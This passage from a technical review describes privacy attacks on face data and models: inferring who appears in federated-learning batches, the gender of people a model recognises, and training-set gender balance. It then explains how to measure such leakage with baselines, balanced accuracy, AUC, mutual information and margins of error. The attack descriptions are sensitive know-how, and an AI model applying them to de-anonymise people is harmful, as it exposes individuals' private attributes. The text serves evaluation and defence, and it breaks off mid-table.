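The conditions favoured the attacker because there was only one other participant, whose batches contained either only images with the trait or none. On FaceScrub, Melis and colleagues made the task harder by mixing the batches. The participants again trained a gender classifier, and the attacker tried to detect whether a particular person appeared in a batch. For three of the five people tested, the AUC was above 0.8 even when half the pictures in the batch showed somebody else. The attacker could also follow a person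 over time, because the scores rose when that person's pictures entered the training and fell when they left.

In one experiment, the participants used Flickr photo albums to train a model that detects young adults, and the attacker tried to infer whether the people in each picture were of the same gender. Melis and colleagues regard inferring this as a first step towards inferring relationships. The attacker's scores clearly showed when the period with same-gender pictures started and ended.

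In all of these inferences, the attacker learns a fact about a batch of pictures, for example that it contains people in sunglasses, rather than guessing the gender of a face in a photograph. The attacker never receives a picture, or even numbers computed from a single picture, since each update in the LFW and FaceScrub experiments combined 32 of them. To detect a particular person, the attacker must already have photographs of that person, so the attack adds nothing about their appearance or gender. It shows that someone else has pictures of them and perhaps when those pictures first appeared, which could be revealing if, for example, it was just after a participant's holiday.

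With more participants, the attacker sees only the sum of everyone's updates and may not be able to tell whose photographs have the trait. The attack also gets weaker. On LFW, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but declined as more were added. In a common variant of federated learning, participants train on all their images before sending an update, and the server averages the results. In this variant, the attacker could detect two people but failed to detect two others, even though pictures of the person being detected made up 80% of one participant's data.

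Simple defences did little in experiments with written reviews instead of faces. Sharing only a tenth of each update reduced the AUC for inferring the writer's home region from 0.93 to 0.84, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training made the attack stronger. In theory, adding enough random noise to hide each participant's whole contribution would limit all of these attacks. Melis and colleagues tried this with a gender classifier on LFW, but with up to 30 participants the noise was too large for the model to learn its task, and they expect the method to work only with thousands of participants.

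### From a finished model: the gender of a person it knows

Some face recognition models take a picture and give a score to each person on a fixed list. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, asked whether an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the scores could learn the gender of the people on the list. The attacker has no photographs of these people and doesn't know their names.

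The attacker starts with public photographs of strangers and uses an image generator to make a female-looking and a male-looking version of each, changing as little else as possible. A separate classifier discards pairs in which the edit failed. The attacker then submits both versions and compares the scores for, say, person 31. Neither picture shows person 31, but if that person is a woman, the female-looking version should usually score a little higher. The attacker adds up the differences over all the pairs and chooses the gender with the higher total. Using many pairs matters because an edit can accidentally change other things. For example, removing someone's glasses could also make them look more feminine.

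Struppek and colleagues tested this on models that recognised 500 people from CelebA, half of them women. The attack inferred the right gender for about 94% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. It needed 10 to 25 pairs to work reliably, and once the edited pictures were made, inferring the gender of all 500 people took about two seconds. Results were similar for models that recognised 1,000 people.

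An attacker who also has the model's weights can do even better with an earlier method, which uses them to reconstruct a typical face for each person and then classifies it. In the same tests, this method got every gender right. Struppek and colleagues had removed CelebA images whose labels were inconsistent for the same person, so the CelebA tests were somewhat cleaner than real-world data.

Training models to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, made this leak worse. On FaceScrub, the attack inferred gender correctly for 93.08% of people when it targeted ordinary models and 96.62% when it targeted these hardened ones, even though the hardened models were about five percentage points worse at recognising people. Struppek and colleagues think that hardened models rely more on features that humans can see, such as hair and eyes, and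 less on subtle patterns of pixels.

If the model lists people by name, the name often reveals their gender without any attack. The attack matters more when the model lists people by anonymous numbers, where gender could be one entry in a profile. The same attack correctly inferred racial appearance for 84% of the people and hair colour for about 82%, with four options for each.

### From a finished model: the gender balance of its training data

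A model can also reveal overall properties of its training data. In *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021) studied classifiers that detect whether someone's mouth is open, and tried to infer from the trained classifier whether men made up at least 70% of its training images.

Parisot and colleagues assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights and can train many similar classifiers, called shadow models. For each of nine network designs, they trained 1,800 shadow models on 2,000 CelebA images each. Men made up more than 70% of the images for half of the models and less than 70% for the other half. They used 1,500 of these models to train a second network, which takes a model's weights as input and predicts whether men made up more than 70% of that model's training images. They kept 200 models for the final test.

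The predictions were right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the design, compared with 50% for guessing. Most designs stayed below 67%, and Parisot and colleagues consider the practical threat low at that level. The test may have been hard, since some training sets were just above the 70% line and others just below it. Parisot and colleagues also point to earlier work that reached almost perfect accuracy with a better way of representing the weights. They had expected larger networks to leak more than smaller ones, but this did not happen.

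Training 1,800 models to answer one question takes a lot of work, and attackers seldom have the target model's weights. *AdversariaLeak*, by Katzav, Giloni and colleagues, describes an easier attack on face-matching models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person. The attacker needs only the model's yes-or-no answers and trains just two substitute models, one entirely on men and one entirely on women. The attacker then takes pairs of pictures that show the same person and alters them slightly until one substitute wrongly answers "different people" while the other is still right. This produces two sets of pairs, one for each substitute, that trigger mistakes typical of a model trained on one gender. The attacker submits both sets to the target model and checks which one causes more errors.

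In tests on CelebA and on MAAD-Face, another labelled collection, the attack always identified the majority gender when men made up 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the people in the training data. It needed 24 to 60 queries. Two earlier attacks made mistakes in some of these tests even with thousands of queries.

The attack answers only "mostly men" or "mostly women", which reveals little about any individual in the training data unless everyone is of the same gender. Its answer can also reflect the wrong data. When the CelebA training set was evenly balanced, the attack should have found no clear difference, but it usually leaned towards "mostly women". Katzav and colleagues had built these models on a network that other researchers had trained on a different collection of celebrities. They report that most people in that collection are women, and suggest that the attack was picking up that collection's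 gender balance instead of CelebA's.

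## When accuracy is better than guessing

An attacker with no data about the faces in LFW can get their gender right more than three times out of four by always answering "male". A gender accuracy of 77% on LFW is therefore not evidence of leakage. To measure attribute leakage, a researcher also needs to know how accurate an attacker would be without the released data. Papers usually call this baseline "random guessing" or "chance", but these terms can refer to quite different things.

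### Four ways to guess

The simplest guesser tosses a fair coin for each image and is right half the time, whatever the share of men.

A guesser who knows what share of the images has each label can guess in proportion to those shares, which on LFW means answering "male" for a random 77.5% of the images. If a share *p* of the images is labelled male, this guesser is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 65.1% on LFW. *scMEDAL for the interpretable analysis of single-cell transcriptomics data* (2024), a study of gene activity in single cells, calculates its "chance accuracy" this way, on the grounds that it is more realistic than assuming classes of equal size.

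The same guesser would do better to give the majority label every time. Someone who answers "male" for a random share *θ* of the images has an expected accuracy of

*θp* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*).

Expected accuracy is linear in *θ*, so it is highest when the attacker always answers "male" or always answers "female". The majority-class baseline is therefore the best expected accuracy for an attacker who knows the share of each gender but nothing about the individual images. This baseline is 77.5% on LFW. On CelebA it is 58.3%, which comes from always answering "female", because only 41.7% of the images are labelled male.

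Many attackers already know something about the person and can predict gender from that. Suppose an attacker has a description of each CelebA picture that says whether the person is wearing lipstick. According to the total of the counts in *SwordBench*, 47.2% of the images show lipstick. Together with the share of men and the correlation Park and He found between lipstick and the "Male" label, this implies that guessing "female" when there is lipstick and "male" when there isn't would be right on about 88% of the images. Nearly all of the mistakes would be on women without lipstick.

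Researchers can put scores with different baselines on one scale by computing

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 for an attacker who only matches the baseline and 1 for one who is never wrong. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) describes the general form, which is to subtract the score expected from chance and divide by the room left for improvement. The table shows what an accuracy of 90% is worth on this scale.

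| Attacker without the released data | Accuracy on LFW | Worth of 90% on LFW | Accuracy on CelebA | Worth of 90% on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Guesses in proportion to the labels | 65.1% | 0.71 | 51.4% | 0.79 |
| Always gives the majority label | 77.5% | 0.56 | 58.3% | 0.76 |
| Knows who wears lipstick | – | – | 88.4% | 0.14 |

An accuracy of 90% is the same improvement over a coin toss on both collections, but on LFW it is a much smaller improvement over always guessing the majority label. As a fraction of the possible improvement over that guess, it scores 0.74 on CelebA's test split, where 61.4% of the images are labelled female, and 0.56 on LFW, where most of the images show men. The LFW score also means that an attacker with 90% accuracy who got every man right would have identified only 56% of the women.

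### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of men and the share of women classified correctly. Always answering "male" gets all the men right and none of the women, so it scores 50% on both LFW and CelebA. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a proposal for standard baselines in yes/no prediction, considers, more generally, guessers who give one answer for a random share *θ* of the cases. If that answer is "male", the guesser gets a share *θ* of the men and 1 − *θ* of the women right, and the average is always 50%.

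Overall accuracy can hide failures in classifiers trained on CelebA. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) tested a network on "Oval Face", "Pointy Nose" and "Big Lips", each of which applies to roughly a quarter of the faces. The network detected these features in fewer than half of the faces that had them, which is worse than random guessing, but it was reasonably accurate on the faces without them. Because most faces lack each feature, its overall accuracy would still look respectable.

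Gender scores on LFW have the same problem. An attacker with 90% accuracy has a balanced accuracy of 78% if all of their mistakes are on women, and 94% if they are all on men.

Balanced accuracy also hides the difference in accuracy between groups. The gender classifier in *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (2020) agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of men's faces and 93.8% of women's, a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, but it was wrong about women roughly five times as often as about men. It therefore mislabeled more women as men than men as women, even though more than twice as many of the faces were men's. It counted 28.9% of the faces on screen as female, and correcting for its errors would raise this to 30.4%.

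The measure is also a poor guide to how far to trust a single answer. If an attacker is right about 90% of men and 90% of women, 93% of the people they call female on CelebA are labeled female. On LFW only 72% are, because men far outnumber women there, so the 10% of men who are misclassified make up more of the people called female.

A balanced accuracy far below 50% also indicates leakage. If a classifier correctly labels only 20% of men and 20% of women, an attacker can reverse its labels and get 80% of each group right.

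Readers need to know whether a figure is plain accuracy or balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes. Liu and colleagues reported 71% for "Wearing Necklace" on CelebA, where always answering "no" is right on 86% of the test images. Their system did worse than that if the 71% is plain accuracy, but much better than guessing if it is balanced accuracy. It is probably plain accuracy, since they mention averaging over the two classes only for a separate set of results.

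### The area under the ROC curve

A gender classifier's ROC curve plots the share of men correctly called male against the share of women wrongly called male, at every possible threshold for answering "male". Melis and colleagues reported the area under this curve, the AUC. For single faces, the AUC is the probability that a random man gets a higher score than a random woman, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the proportion of men in the collection. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* recommends it for collections with unequal numbers of men and women.

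AUC can reveal leakage that both kinds of accuracy miss. Suppose a protection pushes every face's score above the threshold, but men still score slightly higher than women. The classifier labels everyone male, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, but its AUC could be close to 1. An attacker with a few labelled examples of protected faces would notice this and raise the threshold.

A high AUC can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how accurate the attacker's answers are at the threshold they use, which may be a poor one. AUC averages over all pairs of one man and one woman, so an attacker with a modest AUC may still be nearly certain of a few people's gender.

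### Mutual information

Hair colour in CelebA can reveal a person's gender even though accuracy shows no leakage. According to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), 14.9% of the training images have the "Blond Hair" label, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. About 94% of the blond faces are therefore labelled female. An attacker who learns only whether someone is blond guesses gender no more accurately than before, because "female" is still the better guess for people who aren't blond, 48% of whom are men. The AUC is only 0.61. But for the blond people, about one in seven, the attacker's confidence that they are female rises from 58% to 94%.

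Mutual information captures this change in confidence. Let *C* be the gender label and *R* the released data. The attacker's uncertainty before seeing *R* is the entropy

*H*(*C*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit when the two labels are equally common, 0.98 bits on CelebA and 0.77 bits on LFW. If *H*(*C*|*R*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing *R*, the mutual information is

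*I*(*C*;*R*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C*|*R*).

For blond hair it comes to about 0.08 bits.

Nobody can compute this directly for photographs or templates, because that would require knowing the probability of each label for every possible *R*. But an attacker's error rate gives a lower bound on it. Let *Ĉ* be the attacker's guess and *e* the probability that it is wrong.

1. The attacker computes *Ĉ* from *R*, so *Ĉ* cannot contain more information about *C* than *R* does. Hence *H*(*C*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*C*|*Ĉ*).
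2. For someone who knows *Ĉ*, learning the label is the same as learning whether the guess was wrong, because there are only two labels. The remaining uncertainty about *C* is therefore the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong.
3. That uncertainty is at most *H*₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*), since knowing *Ĉ* can only reduce it.

Putting these together gives

*I*(*C*;*R*) ≥ *H*(*C*) − *H*₂(*e*),

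a two-label case of what information theorists call Fano's inequality.

The system that Liu and colleagues published with CelebA had an error rate for "Male" of 2% on CelebA and 6% on LFWA. For CelebA, *H*₂(0.02) is 0.14, so the pictures contain at least 0.98 − 0.14 = 0.84 bits about the label, or 0.82 bits using the test split's share of men. For LFW, *H*₂(0.06) is 0.33, which leaves at least 0.44 bits. This lower bound is about half the one for CelebA, partly because LFW's label was less uncertain to begin with.

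The lower bound on leakage is correctly zero for a classifier that always gives the majority label. An error rate of 98% gives the same bound as one of 2%, so the bound also reflects leakage from a classifier whose answers the attacker could reverse. But a low bound doesn't prove that little has leaked. For blond hair, the bound is zero while the true leakage is 0.08 bits, and for a protected template, a better attacker might raise the bound.

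Mutual information does not show how leakage is spread across people. A value of 0.1 bits could mean that the attacker is slightly better informed about everyone or almost certain about a tenth of them. Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. A photograph encrypted with an ordinary short key still has mutual information with gender, although no attacker without the key could practically work out the gender from it.

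### What the attacker could have predicted anyway

Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in surveys, predicting a missing answer from the other answers. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether published attacks on trained models achieve anything more than imputation does.

The experiments used about 1.7 million records from the 2019 US census data and 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. One small neural network, trained on 50,000 of the census records, predicted whether someone earned more than $90,000. Another, trained on 50,000 of the hospital records, predicted which of 100 operations a patient had. The attacker knows everything in a person's record except one sensitive value, such as gender. A typical attack fills in each possible value, submits the completed records to the model, and picks the value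 for which the model is most confident of the correct income or operation. The attacker used for comparison has no access to the model and trains a separate network on similar records to predict the missing value.

| Accuracy | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
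| Three attacks on the model, without imputation | 57–63% | 6–65% | 57–62% | 58–64% |
| Best attack, combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

On race and ethnicity, all three attacks without imputation did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Two of them ignored how common each race is, which is presumably why they got only 6% of the census records right. The best attack multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability and beat imputation alone by one to five percentage points. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the attacks mostly succeed through imputation. Gender in the census data fits that conclusion least well, because two attacks without imputation scored 63%, four points more than imputation.

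They then gave the attacker the more realistic goal of picking the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. They also varied how many similar records the attacker had.

| Share of the 100 who were Hispanic | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
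| Imputation plus the model's internal values | 64% | 51% | 50% |

How much a released model leaks can depend on what the attacker already knows. The model hardly helped a well-informed attacker, but it helped a poorly informed one a lot, provided they could read the values inside the network, where some units responded more strongly to Hispanic patients.

The leak came from what the model had learned about patients in general. On average, the attack on internal values identified 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed. When Jayaraman and Evans removed those patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still exposed 23 of them. Some researchers consider such inferences ordinary science, not a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans agree when the statistics are already public. But the statistics often aren't public, and the person harmed has no reason to care where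 the inference came from.

### Hair, make-up and clothing as prior knowledge

The lesson applies even more strongly to face images. In the census and hospital records, imputing gender was four to seven percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. In CelebA, predicting gender only from whether the person is wearing lipstick is 30 points more accurate than that guess.

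By the same calculation as for lipstick, a rule based on the heavy make-up label is right on about 80% of CelebA's images. Of the training images with a necktie, 99.8% are labelled male, but only 7% of the images have one, so guessing "male" for those and "female" for the rest is right 66% of the time.

Whether such clues belong in the baseline depends on whether the attacker can get them without the templates. A website might blur the faces in its pictures but leave the hair and clothes visible, and its face templates might later leak. An attacker who has the pictures could already infer most people's gender from hair and clothes, so the templates' leakage is only the improvement over that accuracy. For an attacker who has only the templates, everything they reveal is new, including a gender correctly inferred because a template happens to encode lipstick.

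A researcher can measure the first case by training one attacker on the visible surroundings and another on the surroundings plus the templates, then comparing their accuracy on the same people. Reporting only that the second attacker reached 90% accuracy would count information the website had already published as leakage from the templates.

### How many test images

A score from a limited number of images is partly luck. If the true accuracy is *a* and the *n* test images are independent, 95% of measured scores fall within about

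1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

of *a*. For an attacker reduced to guessing, that is ±7 percentage points with 200 images and ±5 with 400. It takes about 9,600 images to get the margin down to ±1.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to protect the features that a phone sends to a server. An attacker tried to infer from the protected features whether people in CelebA were wearing hats. The test used one type of network and 200 images, half with hats. In one of the best results, the attacker's accuracy fell from 71% to 53%, and at another point in the network it fell from 73% to 50%. Higgins and colleagues describe this as close to a random guess. With only 200 images, a measured 53% is compatible with anything from 46% to 60%. The protection clearly weakened the attack, but the test was too small to establish that the attacker did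 no better than guessing.

Balanced accuracy needs even more images when one group is small. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a tutorial on choosing performance measures, warns that the smaller class may have too few cases for the usual formula to work. A random sample of 200 LFW images would include only about 45 women. If the attacker classifies 90% of them correctly, the margin of error for women alone is roughly ±9 points.

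### Several photographs of one person

The formula assumes that images are independent, but photographs of the same person are not. A classifier that mistakes a man for a woman because of his long hair will probably do so in most of his pictures. If each person has *m* pictures and errors on any two of them have correlation *r*, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

CelebA's test split has almost 20,000 images but only about 1,000 people, so *m*, the average number of images per person, is about 20. For an accuracy of 98%, the simple formula, which treats the images as independent, gives a margin of ±0.2 points. If *r*, the correlation between errors on the same person's images, were 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), the margin would be ±0.4. If the classifier were always right or always wrong on all of a person's images, it would be ±0.9. Researchers can avoid guessing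 *r* by repeatedly drawing a random sample of people, with all of their images, and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

Another solution is to use one picture per person, as *Recognizing Gender from Human Facial Regions using Genetic Algorithm* (2017) did with LFW. This lowers the majority-class baseline from 77.5%, the share of men among LFW's images, to 74.3%, their share among its people. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* lists 12,969 LFW images next to 4,205 males and 1,448 females. These are evidently counts of people, since they add up to less than half the number of images. A baseline calculated from them would be about three points too low for a test on images.

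Using only some of a dataset's pictures can also change the baseline. *Soft Biometrics* (2017) picked 1,679 male and 1,080 female faces from LFW, so always answering "male" would be right 61% of the time. One criterion was that a human annotator could clearly tell the gender, which presumably also made the test easier.

### Keeping people out of both training and test data

Repeated pictures of a person cause a worse problem when they are split between the attacker's training and test data, because the attacker can then recognise the person and reuse their training label. In LFW, 69% of the images show someone who has at least one other picture. If a researcher puts a random 80% of the images into the training set, more than half of the test images will show a person who is also in the training set. A program that matched those people to their training labels and answered "male" for everyone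 else would score nearly 90% without any ability to judge a stranger's gender.

*FaceHop* (2020), which proposes a compact gender classifier, splits LFW at random in this proportion. It first adds mirror images of the women's photographs to make up for the shortage of women, so a photograph can end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. An older network used for comparison scored 93.8%. This is close to the 94% that Liu and colleagues reported on LFWA, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the added images lowered the majority-class baseline to little more than 50% and some of the test faces had probably appeared in the training set.

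Subject-disjoint tests use only people who are absent from the training data, so familiar faces can't inflate accuracy. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* describes a standard procedure for LFW in which researchers divide the people into five groups with similar mixes of age, gender and ethnicity, then test on each group after training on the other four. *Gender Privacy* (2018), which builds on *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, replaced the earlier random split of CelebA with a subject-disjoint one. CelebA's official split is also subject-disjoint, but some papers wrongly describe it as random. One of them, *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026), warns needlessly that familiar faces may have inflated its results.

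Real attackers may have other pictures of their target. But an attacker who recognises the person usually knows their gender already, so a gender test with familiar faces mostly measures recognition.

### What a leakage figure must state

A paper might report that its protection reduced an attacker's gender accuracy on LFW to 60%. An attacker could score 60% by answering "male" for a random 68% of the images, which would mean that nothing has leaked. An attacker who is right about 60% of the men and 60% of the women also scores 60%, but has learned something from the protected data. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the paper gives the accuracy for each gender or the balanced accuracy. If they also know the share of men in the test set, they can work out how far to trust an individual answer.

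The paper should also report the same attacker's accuracy on unprotected data. If that is only 65%, the protection has achieved little and the attacker may be weak. The paper should therefore list the attackers tested and state whether they were trained on protected images. It should also report what other information they had, such as hair or clothing, and how accurately they could predict gender from that alone.

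A paper has to state how many images and how many people were in the test, whether any of those people were also in the attacker's training data, and the margin of error calculated per person. A balanced accuracy of 55% is compatible with guessing if the test used one image each of 200 people who weren't in the training data, but it is clear evidence of a small leak if the test used 10,000 such people.

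## How identity leakage and visual re-identifiability are measured

Gender has only two possible labels in CelebA and LFW, but identity has as many as there are people who might be in the picture. Researchers therefore measure identity leakage by checking how well the released data matches other pictures of the same person.

Papers often merge three kinds of measurement. In verification, a program decides whether two images, such as a blurred photograph and a passport picture, show the same person. In identification, it picks the most likely person from a collection of known faces, called a gallery. A fidelity score measures how closely a released or reconstructed picture resembles the original, regardless of identity, so a stranger photographed in the same pose against the same wall could score higher than a caricature that everyone recognises.

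### Verification and the LFW pair test

In the LFW pair test, a program computes a similarity score for each pair of photographs, usually from their embeddings, and labels the pair "same person" if the score is above a threshold. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, because half of the pairs show the same person. Huang and colleagues also require the program to classify each pair separately. For example, if a photograph has already matched one person, the program can't use that match to rule out everybody else.

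The Labeled Faces in the Wild test has become too easy to distinguish good programs from one another. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best program in 2015 already got 99.77% of the pairs right, which is about 14 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Six of the test pairs have wrong labels, so even a flawless program would score only 99.9%.

High accuracy on balanced pairs can also overstate how reliable matches will be in a search, where nearly all comparisons are between different people. Suppose a program correctly classifies 99% of both same-person and different-person pairs, and compares a photograph with pictures of 10,000 people, one of whom is the right one. It will probably accept the right person, but it will also accept about 100 others, so any single match has only about a 1% chance of being correct.

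To deal with this, researchers score a large number of different-person pairs and choose the threshold that only a small share of them exceed, say 0.1%. The share of same-person pairs above that threshold is the true match rate at a false match rate of 0.1%. If the data contains nothing about identity, both kinds of pair exceed the threshold equally often, so the chance level is also 0.1%.

A leak can barely affect accuracy but show up clearly in the true match rate. For example, a protection might work for 90% of same-person pairs but fail for the other 10%, which still score higher than any pair of strangers. The best possible accuracy on the LFW test would then be 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The true match rate at a false match rate of 0.1% would be about 10%, a hundred times the chance level.

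LFW has too few different-person pairs to test stricter thresholds, since a false match rate of 0.1% is only three of those pairs. ROC, a face recognition company, gives its results on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, using figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests commercial systems. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues used about four billion different-person pairs.

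### Identification and the size of the gallery

In an identification test, the researcher submits the released data as a query, and a program ranks everyone in the gallery by similarity to it. Rank-1 re-identification is the share of queries where the right person ranks first, and rank-5 is the share where the right person is among the first five. With *N* people in the gallery, random ranking gives a rank-1 score of 1/*N* and a rank-5 score of 5/*N*.

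The table shows how gallery size changes the chance level and the number of strangers a program would accept at a given false match rate.

| People in the gallery | Rank-1 by chance | Strangers accepted at 1% | Strangers accepted at 0.1% | Strangers accepted at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 211 | 0.47% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 5,749 (everyone in LFW) | 0.017% | 57 | 6 | 0.006 |
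| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | 0.000008% | 120,000 | 12,000 | 12 |

A rank-1 score of 50% is 50 times chance with a gallery of 100 people and 500,000 times chance with a gallery of a million. The score is also much harder to achieve with the larger gallery, because each added person is another possible lookalike.

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to identify a person as the number of other photographs grows. They took photographs of 80 celebrities from FaceScrub, hid one picture of a celebrity among up to a million photographs from Flickr, and searched for it using that celebrity's other pictures. Programs that were right more than 95% of the time with ten Flickr photographs were right only 35% to 75% of the time with a million, a loss of roughly 4 to 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Two simple methods that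 had done reasonably well on LFW fell below 10%.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews later research that found a similar pattern, with rank-1 scores falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of gallery size between 1,000 and 64,000 people. The right person's similarity score stays about the same as the gallery grows, but the best-matching stranger's score rises.

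Current systems can search far larger galleries than those of 2015. NIST's largest test now uses a gallery of 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), one of the companies that took part. In 2024 results, one of the best systems missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, at a threshold that returned a false match in only 0.1% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery (*NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, ID Tech Wire, 2024). If comparisons with different strangers were independent, doing this with 12 million people would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion comparisons. NIST's main tests use police and border photographs, which are usually clearer than anything an attacker could reconstruct from protected data.

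*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic tests that report rank-1 scores assume the right person is in the gallery, but in real searches that person may be missing. The search still ranks somebody first, and police have arrested innocent people after such searches. The paper proposes checking where the top-ranked person's other pictures rank. If that person is the right one, their other pictures should also rank near the top, whereas a lookalike's tend to rank lower.

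For protected data, a rank-1 score therefore measures the success of an attacker who already knows that the person is one of *N* candidates. An employer trying to work out which of 100 employees appears in an anonymised video would know this, but someone who finds the same video online would not.

### A gallery of 100 people

The test in *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* resembles the employer's search. It uses one clear gallery picture and one query picture for each of 100 people from CelebA. ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, ranked the right person first for 89% of the queries when they were greyscale but otherwise unprotected.

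The protection divides each query into square blocks, replaces every block with its average brightness and adds random noise. It uses smaller blocks on the face than on the background, so that outlines remain usable for tasks such as detecting falls. The noise satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee that a small change to the input changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more noise. In this experiment, a small change meant a change to a single pixel, which can shift the average of an *s* by *s* block by at most 255/*s*² grey levels, so the average size of the noise is 255/(*s*²ε).

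| Blocks on the face | ε | Average noise, in grey levels out of 255 | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | 89% |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 5 | 5.7 | 57% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 10 | 1.6 | 48% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 5 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 0.1 | 159 | 1% |

With only 100 queries, each person counts for one percentage point, and the margin of error on 57% is about ten points. At the two lowest scores, ArcFace identified one or two people correctly, and random guessing would identify one on average.

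The 16-pixel blocks hid almost everyone although their noise was negligible, so the loss of detail must have prevented identification. At an ε of 0.1, the noise obscured the picture. Between these settings, ArcFace still identified up to 57 of the 100 people even though the mathematical guarantee held, because the guarantee covered one pixel and two faces differ in thousands. The study deliberately used such light noise because more would have lowered every score to about 1% and hidden the differences between settings.

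The 57% would probably be lower with a larger gallery, but it could be higher with a better attack. ArcFace compared pixelated queries with clear gallery pictures and was not specially trained on pixelated faces. An attacker could, for example, pixelate the gallery in the same way before comparing.

### Fidelity scores

If an attacker reconstructs a picture from released data, researchers can compare it with the original directly. The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

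PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

so a higher PSNR means a closer resemblance.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. If the windows have average brightness *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ, variances *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ², and covariance *σ*ₓᵧ, then

SSIM = (2*μ*ₓ*μ*ᵧ + *c*₁)(2*σ*ₓᵧ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*ₓ² + *μ*ᵧ² + *c*₁)(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *c*₂)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. The final score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network and measures the distance between the resulting features, so a lower value means a closer resemblance.

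None of these scores depends on who is in the picture. Brightening a portrait by 50 grey levels gives an MSE of 2,500 and a PSNR of about 14 decibels, but anyone who knew the person will still recognise them. Putting a bar over the eyes that covers 4% of the picture and changes each pixel there by 100 levels gives an MSE of only 400 and a PSNR of about 22 decibels. The second picture has the higher PSNR, meaning it counts as closer to the original, although the bar hides more of the person's identity.

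Mathematical guarantees can have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) criticize an earlier privacy measure for covering only squared error, which is one part of privacy. A guarantee that no attacker can get the MSE below 2,500 would still allow the brightened portrait. They also object to measuring privacy by running attacks, because a weak attack makes the data look safer than it is.

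### Whether people agree with the scores

In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested whether fidelity scores match human judgement. They trained 14 classifiers on each of five image datasets, including CelebA. They then reconstructed images from the classifiers' gradients, which participants in federated learning may share.

Annotators judged 100 CelebA reconstructions per classifier. They saw each reconstruction next to an original photograph and said whether both showed the same person. Some reconstructions appeared next to the wrong photograph, so that annotators could not assume a match. Five people judged each pair independently, and the majority decided whether the reconstruction was recognisable.

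Sun and colleagues ranked the 14 classifiers by how many of their reconstructions people recognised, then ranked them again by each fidelity score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of classifier pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table omits minus signs, which only reflect that some scores fall as resemblance increases.

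| Score | τ with human judgement, CelebA | Share of classifier pairs in the same order, CelebA | τ with human judgement, CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
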